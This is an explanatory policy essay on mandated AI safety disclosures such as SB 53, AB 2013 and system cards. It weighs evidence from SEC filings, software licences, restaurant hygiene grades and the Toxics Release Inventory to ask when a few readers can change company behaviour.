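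Vague wording gives a company only limited protection. It is no defence to a claim of public nuisance. Under consumer law, a claim that an advertisement left out an important warning generally depends on what an ordinary customer would have understood. Vague wording may therefore not help much against such a claim, and a warning deep inside a system card may not help either, because most users do not know of system cards.

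Using disclosures in legal action may discourage companies from publishing incident reports more than frameworks. The law requires large developers to have a framework, but much of what OpenAI published about its agents in 2026 went beyond any clear legal duty, and Bonta then quoted some of it against the company. Other developers may decide to investigate or publish less. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of hiding the true extent of its violations, which gives developers a reason to be open. Courts and legislators could strengthen that reason by reducing penalties for companies that report incidents promptly and in full, while keeping them high for companies that conceal incidents.

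A developer can also challenge the duty to publish. xAI argues that a different California law, which requires a summary of the data used to train a model, violates its right to free speech. A district court refused to suspend that law, and xAI appealed, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). LASST and a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups have urged the appeals court to uphold the law. A broad victory for xAI could encourage developers to challenge SB 53 on similar grounds, since its requirements go well beyond a summary of training data.

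## What readers do with disclosures in other fields

Few people read AI safety disclosures closely. The same is true of many older kinds of disclosure, yet some of them seem to have changed how companies behave. Researchers have measured who reads company accounts and software licences, and what happened after governments published restaurant grades and pollution figures. Their results help show when a few readers are enough to change a company's behaviour.

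### Company filings

Listed American companies file an annual report with the SEC, which posts it on a public website, EDGAR. Loughran and McDonald (2017), in *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors*, counted requests in the site's server logs from 2003 to 2012. Investors requested the average company's report only 28.4 times in total on the day of filing and the day after. Advisor Perspectives' *Who Reads Financial Reports?* (2018) quotes another figure from the study, a median of nine requests on the filing day. These counts miss people who read filings through services such as Bloomberg, so the real readership is larger.

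In a stock market, a few readers could still be enough to move a share price, because anyone who spots bad news in a report can profit by betting against the shares, which pushes the price down. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) tested how well this works for changes in wording. It compared annual and quarterly reports filed from 1995 to 2014 with the same companies' reports from a year earlier. One of its measures scores the overlap in words from 0 to 1. "We expect demand to increase" scores 0.91 against the same sentence with "worldwide" added, but only 0.40 against "We expect weakness in sales".

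An investor who bought the companies that had changed the wording of their reports least, and bet against those that had changed it most, would have earned up to 7% a year more than ordinary market risks explain. When the comparison was limited to the section on risks, the figure was over 22%. Prices barely moved when companies filed the reports, but did move months later, when the bad news came out.

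In February 2010, for example, the medical company Baxter filed a report that mentioned its Colleague infusion pump 182% more often than the previous year's. Baxter also changed a warning about possible "additional charges" for the pump to "substantial additional charges". The share price did not react. About two months later, the New York Times reported that regulators were tightening the rules on such pumps, and then that Baxter was recalling its own. The shares fell by more than 20% in about two weeks.

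Cohen and colleagues attribute the delay to inattention. When more investors downloaded this year's and last year's reports together, prices reacted more when the new report was filed and less later. Investors were also better at noticing changes when the text pointed them out with phrases like "compared to last year". Financial tables usually show earlier years' figures beside the new ones, but the text doesn't repeat last year's wording. This strengthens Zhu's case for making AI developers list each material change to a safety framework, since even people with money at stake missed changes they could have found by comparing two public documents.

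Software can now make such comparisons easily, but companies adapt their writing to it. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, found that companies expecting many downloads of their filings by software avoid words that algorithms treat as negative. A developer could similarly word a system card so that a language model's summary of it raises few concerns.

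### Software licences

In 1979 the legal scholar Alan Schwartz and the economist Louis Wilde argued that the few customers who read a contract can protect everyone else. A seller that can't tell readers from non-readers has to offer everyone the same terms, and it will offer good ones if bad ones would drive away enough readers. Scholars and judges have used this "informed minority" argument to oppose regulating the small print.

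*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) checked whether such a minority exists, using a month of browsing records from 45,091 American households that had visited the websites of 66 software companies. In 120,545 visits to software retailers, shoppers opened the licence 55 times. Even among those who began to pay, 6 of 3,534 (0.17%) opened it. In half of the retail visits where shoppers opened a licence, they spent 29 seconds or less on it, though the average licence would take eight to ten minutes to read. The published version (2014) covers 90 companies and again finds one or two readers per 1,000 shoppers.

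A simple example shows why this is too few. Suppose a $100 program costs almost nothing to copy, and a year of customer support costs the seller $20, roughly the share of the price that Bakos and colleagues estimated. With 1,000 buyers, a seller that includes support makes $80,000. If it drops support and loses two buyers who read the licence, it makes $99,800. Dropping support would reduce its profit only if it lost more than 200 buyers.

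Sellers may still offer decent terms to protect their reputations. About three quarters of the software companies in an earlier study by Marotta-Wurgler included some free support.

The informed minority would probably protect other customers even less in the market for frontier models, because a developer can often tell which of its large customers are careful. If a bank reads system cards, the developer can give it a special contract and change nothing for anyone else.

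### Restaurant grades

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurant kitchens for years before an embarrassing hidden-camera television report led it to show diners the results. In January 1998, inspectors began giving each restaurant a card with its hygiene grade, and most cities in the county soon required restaurants to put the card in the window.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie studied restaurant hygiene grade cards using inspection records from 1996 to 1998, tax data on the revenue of 13,544 restaurants, and hospital admissions across California. They found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. A restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score before the cards, but afterwards a restaurant earned about 5% more with an A than with a B. Jin and Leslie also estimated that the cards cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%.

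Leslie told UCLA that the cards worked because customers could understand them and saw them before deciding whether to go in. *Full Disclosure* treated the Los Angeles cards as a model for other disclosure policies. Other evidence supports Leslie's point about timing. *Digitizing Disclosure* later tested hygiene scores on the review site Yelp in San Francisco and found that posting them reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to other restaurants. A prominent alert on the worst-scoring restaurants reduced those intentions by a further 9%.

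The estimate for illness has not held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data to 1983–2009 and added data on illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report. It found that a large salmonella outbreak, mostly from contaminated eggs, had struck southern California in the mid-1990s and was fading when the cards appeared. In 1998 salmonella cases fell by about 20% in Los Angeles County but by 40% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. When the paper applied the original method to the rest of southern California, it found an equally large "effect" of grades, although no county there had changed its grading policy.

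Jin and Leslie maintained in their reply, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), that illness had declined in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state. They acknowledged that the decline was not statistically significant compared with the rest of southern California. For the grade cards to explain that pattern, they would have had to improve hygiene in places that did not use them, an idea Handan-Nader and Ho challenged in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (2019). The outbreak seems the better explanation for most of the drop.

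Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so there is still good evidence that diners and restaurants responded to the cards. Grades may have improved health in New York City. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reported that after the city began posting grades, its salmonella rate fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state.

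Inspection scores can rise because inspectors become more lenient, even when kitchens are no cleaner. The Transparency Policy Project cites research by Ho, who found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

Under a 1986 law, American factories that release more than a set amount of a listed toxic chemical must report how much they released. The government publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. The inventory is probably the closest precedent for disclosures about severe AI risks, because pollution mostly harms people who are not the polluter's customers.

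Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, studied how journalists and investors reacted when the government first released companies' emissions data in 1989. He found that shares in the companies that had reported emissions did worse than the market's movements would predict. The data gave investors new information about companies that might face clean-up costs, lawsuits or stricter rules, which they could use without reading a long report. Between 1988 and 1999, reported emissions fell by about 40%.

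That fall does not prove that publication worked, because factories also had to obey ordinary pollution rules and supplied the figures themselves. Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* examines oil refineries plant by plant and questions the common belief that disclosure caused the reductions. Earlier studies found that households ignored the inventory, but the economist Nicholas Sanders found that people revised their beliefs about local pollution when the government published additional data.

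Newspapers may have helped by bringing the figures to people who would not have looked them up. Campa (2012), in *Press and Leaks*, used data on 25,523 plants from 1998 to 2009 and found that plants with more newspapers nearby received more coverage of their emissions. In her model, fear of coverage can lead a company to cut emissions before any story appears.

### The case against mandated disclosure

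The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that laws requiring companies to inform people usually fail. Their argument has four main premises:

1. Lawmakers require disclosure too readily, because it costs the government little and provokes less opposition than other regulation.
2. The choices it is meant to improve are complicated, so a full explanation is long and a short one leaves out things that matter.
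3. Most people do not want to study unfamiliar choices, and many lack the knowledge to understand what they are told.
4. Each disclosure competes for attention with all the others that people receive.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider conclude that people seldom read disclosures, understand them and make better choices as a result, and that adding more information makes this worse. Ho and colleagues quote them calling disclosure a "spectacular failure". Ben-Shahar and Schneider once treated the Los Angeles restaurant grades as a successful simplification, but later doubted the reported 20% fall in illness.

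The evidence on software licences fits their argument well, and so does the survey finding that most ordinary users have never heard of system cards. But their argument assumes that people are reluctant to study unfamiliar choices, which is much less true of professionals. A regulator or an insurance underwriter is paid to read difficult documents and can learn what the terms mean.

The usual reply is that ordinary people don't need to read disclosures if intermediaries, such as journalists, researchers and charities, read for them. Campa's evidence on newspapers supports this, but the software study shows its limits. Bakos and colleagues checked whether shoppers learned about licences from 25 popular review and news sites. In 148,552 visits to software companies, only three shoppers looked at anything about licences on those sites, and one of the pages they viewed was a joke. An intermediary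 can protect other people only if its findings reach them when they are choosing, or if it can put pressure on the company itself.

Intermediaries also need funding. A person who spends a week checking a system card does all the work, but most of the benefit goes to other people, who pay nothing for it. Markets therefore tend to produce too little of this work, which helps explain why several of the closest readers of AI safety documents rely on donations.

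### Three gaps in training-data laws

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this research to laws that require AI developers to describe their training data. Its main American example is AB 2013, the California law that xAI is challenging in court. It identifies three mistaken assumptions behind such laws, each of which leaves a gap between a law's stated aims and its results.

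A disclosure can comply with a law without serving the law's purpose. AB 2013 requires a developer to say whether its training data includes personal information, but it does not provide a way to search the data, which someone would need to find out whether a model was trained on their medical blog. Similarly, a company can satisfy SB 53 with a summary of its tests that is too general for an outsider to check.

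Disclosures may also be inaccurate. Shen and colleagues give the example of food labels, which people often cite as a model for AI. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of products in a random sample misstated their vitamin A and C content, but it later stopped doing random checks. Between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. A developer that discloses honestly may also expose itself to a copyright suit that costs far more than the penalty for disclosing too little.

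Competitors sometimes sue over a company's misleading claims. The juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over its claims about a pomegranate drink, under a federal law that lets businesses challenge a rival's deceptive statements. A frontier developer that lost customers to a rival's false safety claims might be able to sue in the same way, and its staff would understand the evidence better than most prosecutors would.

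Accurate information may not change what companies do. Customers may not understand it, or may have no better product to switch to if every developer trains on much the same data. Companies can also respond unhelpfully. After American law began to require labels to disclose sesame, more products listed it, partly because companies risked little by over-reporting it.

Shen and colleagues recommend that each disclosure law have a clear purpose, a standard format, support for intermediaries, and a single agency with enough resources to enforce it. Food labelling shows that a disclosure rule may achieve little if nobody checks the disclosures.

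### When a few readers are enough

As with software support, a company has a financial reason to improve when its readers can cost it more than the improvement would. If better safeguards cost a developer $50 million a year, more than 200,000 subscribers paying $20 a month would have to cancel before the lost revenue exceeded that cost. A single customer whose contract brings in more than $50 million a year in profit could have the same effect, so the number of readers matters less than how much each can cost the company.

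Four conditions seem to separate the more successful disclosures from the others:

- The disclosure contains a simple measure. Diners could use a letter grade, while investors missed important changes buried in text.
- The reader has a choice to make and sees the measure in time. Los Angeles already inspected restaurants, but revenue did not respond to hygiene until diners saw the results at the door.
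- A bad result quickly costs the company something. Restaurants with a B earned less, whereas software sellers could ignore the few people who read their licences.
- Someone checks that the information is true. Official inspectors visited the kitchens, whereas the FDA's sample shows how unreliable unchecked labels can be.

These cases are too few to show that every condition is necessary, and reported toxic emissions fell even though factories supplied their own figures. But the conditions are useful for comparing the people who might read AI safety disclosures, and none of the groups below clearly meets all four.

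| Reader | Simple measure | Choice to make | Quick cost to developer | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | Sometimes, a striking test result | What to report | Bad publicity, with uncertain effects | Limited |
| Researchers and watchdogs | Sometimes, a score above the company's own limit | Whether to object publicly | Only if others act | Good only with inside access |
| Rating projects | Yes, a grade or score | How to rate each company | Little visible so far | Strong only when they test models |
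| Customers | No common one | What to buy and how to use it | Yes, if the customer is large | Can test ordinary performance, but rarely severe risks |
| Investors | None for severe risk | Whether to buy or sell | Possible, but hard to detect | Some, through liability for false statements |
| Insurers | None for severe risk | Whether to insure and at what price | Small for the richest developers | Can ask for private evidence |
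| Legislators | A missing document is easy to spot | Whether to investigate or change the law | Usually slow | Depends on their power to demand answers |
| Attorneys general and regulators | A specific broken promise | Whether to investigate or sue | Large but slow | Strong, through subpoenas or formal requests |

Restaurant hygiene grades are based on inspections of the kitchen, and diners see them on a card at the door. The Future of Life Institute also gives AI companies letter grades, but it has to assume that the companies' official reports are true, and a company choosing a model may never see the developer's grade.

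Even a well-placed, verified grade might not work as well for AI as for restaurants, because diners mostly want to avoid food poisoning, while a hospital, a bank and a software firm want different things from a model. Leslie raised a similar concern about grading health insurers, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005). He also warned that insurers might change their behaviour to earn a better grade even if the criteria were wrong. An AI developer could do the same to score better on a published jailbreak test.
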